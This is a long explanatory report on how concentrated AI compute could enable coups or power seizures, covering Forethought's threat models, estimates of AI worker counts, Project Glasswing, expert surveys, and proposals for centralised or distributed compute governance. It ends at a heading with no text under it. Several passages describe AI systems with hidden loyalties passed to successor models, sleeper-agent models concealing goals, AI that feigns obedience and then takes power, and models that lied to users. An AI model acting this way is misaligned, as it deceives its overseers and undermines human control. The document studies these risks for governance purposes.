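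In that scenario, nobody has to be planning a coup when the robots are deployed. The obvious fix is to build AI that refuses illegal orders, but armed forces may not want a machine to overrule a general on whether an order is legal. Existing military AI follows instructions, and a human operator judges whether they are legal.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve their users or the public while serving one person. Forethought thinks leaders inside AI companies pose the greatest risk, especially if AI has already replaced most of their technical staff, because then no employee would need to know about the loyalty. AI systems that help to build their successors could pass the loyalty on, and a government might later buy a compromised system without knowing it. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These experiments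 make hidden loyalties believable, but it would be much harder to make a loyalty that survives several generations of training and determined efforts to find it.

The third risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use powerful AI capabilities that nobody else has. This makes the other two worse. A leader could ask the AI how to get loyal systems adopted, and a company far ahead of everyone else could hide a loyalty in its systems that outside auditors lacked the skill to detect. Exclusive access also depends least on changes in the rest of the world. A company can have exclusive access to a model on the day it finishes training it, while loyal or compromised AI workers matter only once governments and armed forces rely on them.

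### How many AI workers a group could command

A model does nothing until it runs on chips, so the inference compute a group controls limits how many AI workers it can have. The calculation can be done in tokens, the pieces of text, about three-quarters of a word each, that a language model reads and writes:

AI workers = (chips × operations per chip per day) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per working day)

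Suppose one person could direct all the inference compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, that was about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 870,000. The other inputs come from an article by Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025:

- In practice, 480,000 H100-equivalents can do about 10²⁵ operations a day, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ each.
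- GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token. The example assumes 300 billion.
- GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. The example assumes 300,000, or 2.4 million for an eight-hour day.

The chips can then do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day, enough for 58 trillion tokens. At 2.4 million tokens per worker per day, that is about 24 million AI workers, or 28 for each H100-equivalent.

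This is only a rough guide. Denain and his coauthors counted fewer chips and also used evidence on how much people use ChatGPT. Their median was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Scaling that median to 870,000 chips gives 13 million. These workers can also do only the tasks the model can do, so 24 million of them would not have amounted to an army or a civil service.

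Forethought estimates the number differently, by comparing chips with the human brain. Estimates of the brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. A company with 10²³ operations per second in 2030 could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI systems at human speed, if they were as efficient as a brain. Each could work around the clock, so it would do the work of nearly five people. For the same OpenAI chips, counting tokens gave 7 million workers, but Epoch AI gets only about 100,000 when it uses a middle value for the brain.

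Even so, a small part of a large fleet could do a lot of work. One per cent of the 24 million would be 240,000 workers, while all the frontier developers together employed something like 10,000 people in 2025. A plotter would need to take over only part of a company's compute, enough to do the work without asking anyone else.

But a group's opponents would have AI workers too, so its share of compute matters as well as the absolute amount. OpenAI was using only about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. No frontier developer's AI workers could have outnumbered everyone else's if the rest of the world had used its chips against that developer. To get an overwhelming advantage, a developer would have needed much better models than its rivals, or opponents who were slow to respond.

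Forethought warns that if a model does its best work only with a lot of inference compute, a few owners of that compute could have capabilities that other users of the same model lack.

### How a small lead could grow

AI that does AI research could produce much better models. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Part of this growth comes from more chips, and much of the rest comes from algorithmic progress. In 2025, the compute needed to train a model of a given quality was falling about threefold a year.

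Once AI can do AI research, better methods give a company more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better methods. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader automates its research, and automation makes progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as would once have taken 30 months. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and the AI researchers would need chips for their experiments, which would slow them down. People disagree about whether such a lead would last, but a coup might need it for only a short time.

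Forethought considers the danger much greater if one AI project is far ahead of the others. Several projects of similar strength could check each other's systems for hidden loyalties and supply governments with AI that monitors for threats. Rising development costs could leave fewer companies at the frontier, or a government could merge them.

### Concentration inside a company

The risk would remain even if several companies were equally powerful, because a few people inside one of them could still control its strongest AI. A chief executive could limit access to the best model for security or productivity, and both reasons might be good. Figures on who owns or uses compute count each company as a single actor, so readers cannot tell from them whether hundreds of engineers or only two or three executives know what a company's chips are doing.

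Employees are currently an important check on a company's leaders. They can notice a strange training run, refuse to work on it, or tell the board or the press. A company that replaces its engineers with AI loses that check, even if its share of the world's compute stays the same. If five evenly matched companies did this, competition might keep any of them from dominating the market while each still gave one person enormous power.

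Forethought therefore recommends that no team or small group of executives have much stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else in the company, whether through better models or extra compute.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic created a real case of exclusive access in spring 2026, when it decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. According to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post from May 2026, Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for more than 25 years in an operating system known for its security. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks.

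Anthropic at first let only its own staff and a few customers use the model. It then gave access for defensive work to the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud division and the bank JPMorgan Chase. According to the post, the main reason was that securing the world's computer systems could take years, while AI capabilities would advance a great deal within months. If the companies that run important systems could fix flaws in them first, attackers who later had similar models would find fewer to exploit. The delay also gave Anthropic time to test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaved as intended.

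The post calls this sensible and says that Anthropic had by all accounts behaved responsibly. But it raises the concern that a private company was deciding by its own criteria which organisations deserved protection and which could be trusted with a dangerous tool, without agreed rules or democratic accountability. Governments that need an American company's permission to defend their own networks may feel they have lost some sovereignty. Anyone planning a coup would also have a reason to pressure or infiltrate the company that controls access.

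Another post, *The coup that arrived early*, suggests that these events made Forethought's threat models look like a description of the present. That goes too far, because Glasswing involved one kind of capability, and Anthropic shared it with some of the world's largest companies, several of which compete with one another. Nobody has suggested that Mythos was secretly loyal to anyone, and no army depended on it.

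Project Glasswing also came close to what Forethought had recommended a year earlier, which was to give powerful hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems and to have several parties monitor how those people use them. But Forethought also wants outsiders to share in decisions such as who gets access, whereas Anthropic chose its partners itself.

### How experts rate the risk

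For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks, including power centralisation. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

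For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-wide damage to something like democracy. They did this for two futures, one with no new safeguards against AI risks and one with practical, cost-effective ones.

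| Risk | Average severity (1–5), no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth of the 24 risks by average severity. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The experts rated it about as severe as racing, but expected practical safeguards to reduce the chance of catastrophe much less for power centralisation than for racing. One of them called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

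These ratings do not measure the chance of a coup. The study defines power centralisation to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality, so an expert could give it a high rating without expecting anyone to seize power. A $100 billion loss is also a much lower threshold than the end of a democracy. The 18% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%, and the experts disagreed especially strongly about how likely the worst outcomes were.

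Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk take concentrated power about as seriously as racing, but weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

The experts also rated the companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable to AI risks, and gave them comparatively little responsibility for dealing with those risks. If they are right about the vulnerability, many compute owners bear only a small share of the harm that AI might do, which makes a self-interested owner dangerous.

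### Whether concentration amounts to catastrophe

The main objection is that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself. Google, for example, owns an enormous amount of AI compute and has not overthrown a government. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the ways of correcting it fail. They count people as permanently disempowered only if no realistic way remains to recover their influence, so a dictatorship that lasted ten years would not be enough to prove permanent disempowerment.

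In a formula adapted from one of theirs, the probability of a permanent seizure is p(1 − Q), where p is the probability that a small group seizes power with AI and Q is the probability that society later restores checks on that group's power. If p is 10% and Q is 90%, the result is 1%. Concentrated compute may raise p, but the objection is that this gives no information about Q.

Forethought's answer is that AI would lower Q as well. Strikes and civil disobedience work because rulers need people to do things, and they lose their force when AI can do those things instead. A new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped with the coup, and could use AI to pursue the same goals far into the future. If AI had also made the country much stronger than all others, foreign governments could not do much about it. If all this reduced Q from 90% to 50%, the probability of a permanent seizure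 would rise from 1% to 5%, even with p unchanged. (These percentages are only illustrations.)

The answer is convincing for a society that has already automated its army and much of its economy, but less so for the years before that, when a plotter would still need engineers, officers and suppliers, and rival companies and other governments would have powerful AI of their own. If lawmakers, companies and armed forces have not built other checks by the time AI replaces the people who could refuse to help, an attempt to seize power could go unstopped.

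Forethought's argument holds whether or not AI does what its users want. AI that follows instructions could obey someone trying to seize power. AI that only pretends to follow instructions might help a coup succeed and then take power for itself. In a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter suggests that a coup attempt would make an AI takeover much more likely, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could hardly use people to keep it under control. If so, an attempt to concentrate power could also cause people to lose control of AI.

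### The proposed safeguards

Forethought's proposals aim to prevent anyone from secretly using powerful AI to help with a coup. Forethought wants developers to publish rules for how their models behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do in some form, and to include rules that would prevent coups. For example, models should obey the law and refuse to help anyone give another model a hidden loyalty or get around a company's security. Contracts could impose similar limits on governments, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard a government may fight them.

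Someone also has to interpret the rules in unclear cases. Training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote them would give the writer too much power, while training it always to defer to a committee would give the committee the means to stage a coup. Forethought has no complete solution, but recommends testing the rules and the models in advance on a very large number of difficult cases.

Monitoring a company's internal use of AI is the safeguard most directly connected to compute. Forethought suggests that developers log what their staff ask AI to do and check unusual activity against each person's duties. Projects that need a lot of compute should require approval from more people, since they are more likely to produce a powerful model that lacks safeguards or has a hidden loyalty. Trusted outsiders should also know who is using the most capable AI, for what purpose and with how much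 compute. Security has to hold against the most senior executives as well as hackers. Independent auditors need access to training data and model internals to look for hidden loyalties.

Sharing access is meant to stop anyone from having a capability alone. How widely to share it depends on the harm that other users could do:

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
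| Strategy and general intellectual work | Usually the public |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | Employees in several teams, and outside auditors |
| Weapons research | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers and divide control of it, so that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Having several suppliers would not help much if they all built their systems with the same underlying model, because one hidden loyalty could spread to all of those systems.

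The people these safeguards are supposed to restrain could remove many of them. Forethought concedes this, but points out that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their access or their say. Many leaders might also never plan a coup but take an easy opportunity for one, so removing the opportunity could be enough. Some safeguards would slow researchers down, which would make those safeguards hard to keep during a race to develop AI.

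Forethought also advises governments not to put all frontier AI development into a single project unless this is needed to reduce other risks. It accepts that a single project could reduce racing between developers, leave more resources for safety and better protect models from theft.

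## The view that fewer owners under supervision would be safer

A single project is the extreme case of a broader idea, that a government can supervise a few large owners of compute much more easily than thousands of small ones. Supporters accept that concentrated compute would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But concentration also helps a regulator find the hardware, set conditions on its use and check that companies and countries keep their promises.

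### Why compute is easier to govern than software

The standard version of the argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They point to four properties of compute. Outsiders can detect it, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use huge amounts of power, and only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Chips are easy to count and their speed is easy to measure. Finally, a handful of companies control the key steps in making them. In Sastry and colleagues' ratings, nothing else that goes into AI scores high on all four:

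| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Thieves can copy a finished model, and each copy runs on so few chips that a regulator would struggle to find it. This is one reason Sastry and colleagues want some rules to apply before a model exists.

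Regulators could use compute in three ways. They could monitor AI development by requiring cloud companies and developers to report large training runs and by keeping an international register of chips. They could steer chips towards useful work, such as safety research. And they could enforce rules, for example with chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence, or that begin a large training run only when several parties have approved it. Nuclear weapons have locks that work on a similar principle.

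Sastry and colleagues consider the enforcement ideas speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases. Hackers or a misaligned AI could hijack a remote off switch, and anyone able to veto training would gain a great deal of power. A regulator can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing just by locating it, so it would need the owner to report that. This is easier because just five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

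### How well the argument has held up

The argument depends on dangerous models needing a lot of compute, but the amount they need keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute required for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a regulator decides that training runs above 10²⁷ operations are dangerous. A run of that size would occupy about 500,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Two years later, reaching the same capability in 100 days would take about 56,000 chips at the slowest estimated rate of progress, or about 140 at the fastest. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the clusters it needed to find might eventually be too small to detect. *The Closing Window* suggests that regulating AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train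 a catastrophically dangerous model.

Sastry and colleagues anticipated the problem, but they expected the most capable models to keep needing the most compute, so a regulator could still watch the leaders while older capabilities became cheap. That helps if the main danger comes from whoever is ahead, but less so if a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a pathogen, is dangerous in anyone's hands. For that case, they suggest using the compute that governments can regulate to protect society from what people do with unregulated compute.

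Training thresholds also miss abilities that a model gains after training. A model can often solve harder problems by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, and this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that thresholds are still useful as a first screen, but that governments need to govern inference too. Heavy inference also needs large data centres, so governments could still regulate it through compute. But the regulator would have to monitor what those data centres do every day, which is far more intrusive than approving a few training runs a year.

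Developers may eventually not need large sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Nobody can switch off such a network from one place. These models are small by current standards, but if the technique keeps scaling, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. For now, the leading developers still depend on specialised chips in large data centres. Mueller therefore goes too far, in an objection discussed in the same paper, by calling AI compute "just distributed computing" and arguing that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Compute remains a good way to supervise the biggest developers, but algorithmic progress makes it less effective for stopping everyone else.

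### Three designs

People who want to use this concentration disagree about how much they want. Some would combine all Western frontier development into one project, and others would give a monopoly to a group of countries. A looser proposal would leave companies in charge but keep most of the hardware in democracies.

| Design | Who would own the compute | Who would control its use | What would restrain the controller |
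|---|---|---|---|
| One Western project | Not settled: the US government or companies working with it | The project's leaders and the US government | Rules on transparency, lobbying and shared access |
| International project | The project, whose shares belong to governments and investors | Member governments, by weighted vote | Supermajorities, off switches and divided model files |
| Coalition of democracies | Mostly private companies, as now | The companies, under the laws of host countries | National laws, common standards and rival companies |

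### One Western project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Its first priority is for the project to keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people. If it were not on track, a project without domestic rivals could stop, whereas a company that stopped would lose customers to its competitors.

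Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar, compares this arrangement with having several projects. They count development as centralised only if a single project does all the initial training of frontier models, so a system where several companies need a licence to train would not qualify.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete, and regulation could slow companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western compute could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when AI becomes dangerous. But China might respond by centralising too, and American politicians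 who had created the project to beat China might find it hard to pause.

Security against theft is probably the best argument for a single project, which would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post gives an example with made-up numbers. Spies have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. If they have to divide their efforts among three projects, their chance might fall to 33% for each, but their chance of stealing at least one model would be 70%. For the three projects together to be as secure as the single one, each would have to keep the spies' chance to about 21%.

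The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent and that each would be as bad as losing the single project's model. Davidson and Hadshar reply that a national project would be a more tempting target, and that China might try to steal from it sooner. The national project could also employ more people who could leak secrets. For example, three companies with 100 staff each might become one project with 1,000. One of the two expects that the US government could provide strong security for two to five projects.

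Centralising could also change the speed of progress, though people disagree about whether it would speed up or slow down. More compute in one place would speed up development, while bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas would slow it down. Another commenter thinks the slowdown would be massive and is the most important consideration, which would favour centralising if safety research needs time. One of the two replied that bureaucracy could make a project less competent at reducing risk as well as slower. The commenters' historical examples did not settle the matter. The Manhattan Project sped up work on the atomic bomb, but hardly any Western work on it existed beforehand. Fusion research slowed after one reactor design won most of the government money, although some blame the materials of the time instead.

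The main drawback is concentrated power. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else, and fewer independent experts could expose wrongdoing or find a hidden loyalty. It would also work more closely with the government. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and barring the project from political lobbying and investing in media companies. But a monopoly would share its technology only because a rule required it to, whereas competing companies share theirs because they need customers. Davidson and Hadshar have not seen a plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring the rules once it was powerful enough.

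Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, although they call the question very unclear. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks the probability is much higher could accept the rest of their analysis and still want a single project.

### Whether each extra project is another chance of disaster

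In the most forceful reply to Davidson and Hadshar, a commenter compares building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, so the danger grows even if nobody is racing. The commenter would like one careful project to inspect each ball, use any aligned AI to improve alignment research, and draw again only when the odds are much better.

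Davidson answers that one good project could save the rest. It might share a method for aligning AI, or produce such clear evidence of danger that every other developer had to respond. The two positions can be compared by assuming that each project has an independent 40% chance of solving alignment. If a single failure is fatal, five projects have about a 1% chance of avoiding disaster, because all five must succeed. If a single success is enough, their chance is about 92%. With only one project, the chance is 40% in both cases. The value of having more projects therefore depends on whether an aligned AI could protect people from a misaligned one built by someone else.

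The commenter doubts that it could, because people are easy to kill or threaten, and because the most reliable defences, such as controlling who uses advanced chips, amount to centralisation anyway. Davidson thinks that a good project does more to save the others at current levels of capability and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. In a later exchange, both became somewhat less confident that customers would push companies towards safety, because people had kept using capable models that lied to them. Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

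That position allows supervision without a monopoly. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve the training of any much more capable model while several companies continued to compete. To stop the leader from getting too far ahead, a government could make it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell rivals the weights (the trained parameters) of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best.

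### An international project with a monopoly

William MacAskill's design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would keep the advantages of a monopoly but divide control between countries. It draws on Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites. The United States backed Intelsat partly to stop the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

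The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner.

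The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would forbid members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. Members would also have to let inspectors check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved. Countries that followed the rules would get a share of the profits, and any that broke them would lose all AI-related trade.

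With 52% of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. The others could not pass a major decision without it, because they would have at most 48% of the votes. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have just over two-thirds of the votes, and the only remaining check would be the need for five other founders to agree.

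Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches to shut them all down. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own. That would be easier to accept but a weaker check, because the American chips would survive.

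The winner of the AI race could become a world government in practice, which is the reason for such drastic measures. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a company's AI would by default obey its chief executive or its board, neither of which has any experience of governing political power. If several governments shared control, the others could resist one that turned authoritarian. The arrangement would also be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

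MacAskill tentatively considers this the best feasible option, but he worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. He has become more hesitant since first writing about it. It now seems more likely to him that an AI-driven surge in progress would be modest, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly.

### A coalition of democracies

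*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a much looser arrangement, in which democracies would build and govern AI infrastructure together through a network of agreements. The number of owners would not have to fall, and no new body would run the chips. The aim is to keep compute under governments that answer to voters, and to share the work and the benefits among them.

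The countries that host data centres could tax, inspect and regulate them. Common rules on testing, transparency and accident reporting would apply across borders. Members would do safety research together, and those that met shared standards, such as on data centre security, could get better access to advanced chips. The United States already leads a supply-chain coalition called Pax Silica, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as more transactional than earlier policy and less concerned with restricting access to frontier AI.

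Governments may have more bargaining power over data centres than they realise. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States about $543 million, over 5% of its lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less. A government that can approve projects quickly can therefore ask for a lot in return. The report's examples mainly concern clean energy and paying for the grid, but a government could ask for safety inspections in the same way.

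The safety argument is that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures and punish people who report them, as happened before the Chernobyl disaster. A clear democratic lead would also reduce the pressure to cut corners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say their goal is to help democracies gain ground on their rivals, not to speed up construction overall. But most of their domestic proposals would speed up construction, and China could respond by building faster too.

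Of the three designs, this one does least to restrain whoever controls the compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a country hosting an American company's data centre does not control the models inside it. The host could threaten to shut the data centre down, and they think even a single-digit percentage of global supply would give that threat some force. But most advanced AI computing clusters are in the United States, so its allies could penalise an American government or company that abused its power, but could not stop it.

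### Whether supervision would protect the incumbents

Critics object that rules for a few supervised firms would mostly protect those firms. An audit can cost a small company as much as a large one. A rule that cost $100 million a year would be a minor expense for Anthropic, which now spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute, but it would take a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spent $500 million a year. Large companies can also lobby for requirements that their rivals will struggle to meet. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that powerful companies may try to capture their regulators. Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which may strengthen the suspicion that large developers want these rules for their own benefit.

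In response, proponents such as Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale AI compute from the rules, so incumbents would bear the costs and a start-up would pay nothing until it approached the frontier. They would also have regulators, rather than cloud companies, decide who may use large amounts of compute, because cloud companies profit from granting access. Even without such rules, the market is already concentrated because frontier development is so expensive.

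This is a good answer while the threshold is high. As algorithms improve, however, the threshold must fall to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities, and it will then start to cover smaller companies. Regulators would have to choose between exempting those companies and covering the models they were worried about.

Some proponents would also defend part of the barrier to entry. If more rivals mean more racing, as the economic models suggest, keeping out a sixth or seventh company is a benefit. The existing companies would then need strict limits on how they used their position, such as the requirement to share access with competitors. A single project would need those limits most, because its customers would have no other supplier and the government enforcing the limits would also be its partner.

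## The view that computing power should be spread more widely

Some people object to keeping new developers out because they think a few companies already have too much say over AI. They think this does harm long before any accident or coup, because the companies that own the chips decide what AI is for, and questions that don't interest those companies go unanswered, including some about the safety of their own models. They want universities, small firms and public bodies to have their own computing power, or some other way to influence what companies build.

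### How ownership could shape research

Frontier AI has very high fixed costs. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars. If it costs $2 billion, a company with 500 million users has to recover $4 from each of them, while a company with a million users has to recover $2,000 from each. A university, with no customers to charge, would need to raise the whole amount from grants and donors.

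Researchers therefore turn to the companies that have the chips. Some take jobs at AI companies, while others stay at universities and rely on free cloud credits or on models that companies have released. The credits pay for work that researchers could not otherwise afford. But Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that depending on a few providers may steer research towards topics that suit their platforms. This dependence also makes it awkward for researchers to investigate those providers.

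The available hardware can affect which ideas seem promising, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Researchers neglected neural networks for years, partly because the computers of the time did not suit them. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that very large models now suit the hardware and earn money for the cloud companies that bought it. Those companies have a strong incentive to keep AI research focused on very large models, whether or not a cheaper approach would work.

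Research with no commercial value is likely to suffer. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) give the examples of models for neglected tropical diseases and for languages with few resources. They also worry that independent checks on powerful models will suffer. Companies have good reasons to look for faults in their products, but fewer reasons to publish what they find. A co-author at Google reportedly lost their job over a paper critical of large language models, which a tenured professor could have published safely.

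### The gap between companies and universities

Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). They took 2012 as the turning point because a neural network trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won an image-recognition contest that year and made deep learning popular. To estimate what would have happened without the rise of deep learning, they used conferences in other areas of computer science, which it had hardly affected, as a comparison.

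Compared with that estimate, the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked from 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those from 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. This is fairly strong evidence that deep learning favoured rich institutions, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason, because those institutions also had more data and could pay for scarce experts. Ahmed and Wahed's argument that compute was the reason rests mainly on an analysis of the words in the papers.

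AI researchers also moved to industry. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. In the life sciences, the share was between 30% and 40%. Companies' hiring of AI professors grew eightfold after 2006. Researchers who stayed in universities struggled to get chips, and Canada's national computing platform could meet only 20% of academic demand for them.

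Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the most compute-intensive quarter of about 650 notable models. Universities produced around 65% of that quarter in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. In 2021, teams with an industry author at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

The newest figures are more lopsided. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, companies made 87, universities made one, and the two together made another five, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI selects these models by hand, so the list is not a full count, and most academic AI research does not aim to produce models that would qualify. Still, the list leaves little doubt that companies build the leading systems.

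The best recent evidence on academics' access to computing power is a 2024 survey, *$100K or 100 Days*, in which 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. According to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical respondent could use about four chips at a time. Some could get 8 to 16 for a few days. A professor at one American college had no cluster, only four gaming chips in a desktop computer.

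Researchers use more hardware than they used to. Among language-processing papers that reported how many chips they used, the share using only one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). But only 11.7% of the 2025 papers used nine or more, and the largest amounts were concentrated in work that involved companies.

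### Effects on what researchers study

In a separate analysis, Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million publications in 25 areas of machine learning. When words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in an area's abstracts, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modelling. This fits the idea that universities retreat from research they can't afford, but it could also mean that companies move into commercially promising areas and bring their expensive methods with them.

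Academics have also turned to studying models that companies release. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, which gave many outside researchers something to work on. The number of NeurIPS papers about BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65.

Companies are less open than academic researchers about how they build their models. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, purely academic teams released their code 81% of the time. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that purely industrial teams did so about 49% of the time, though the sample is small. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. Withholding code makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims.

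Some evidence doesn't fit a simple divide between companies and universities. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that compute was correlated with national funding and citations, but not strongly with whether researchers worked in universities or industry. In *$100K or 100 Days*, 57% of the academics used their chips to analyse models, so academic scrutiny has not stopped.

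These studies show that universities have almost stopped building the largest models and that companies disclose less. They suggest but do not prove that important safety questions go unstudied as a result, since research that never happened is hard to count. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, a 2023 survey of researchers in natural language processing, found that 57.4% had been unable to run experiments because they lacked compute. No one knows how many of those experiments would have revealed a danger in a frontier model.

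### Public compute

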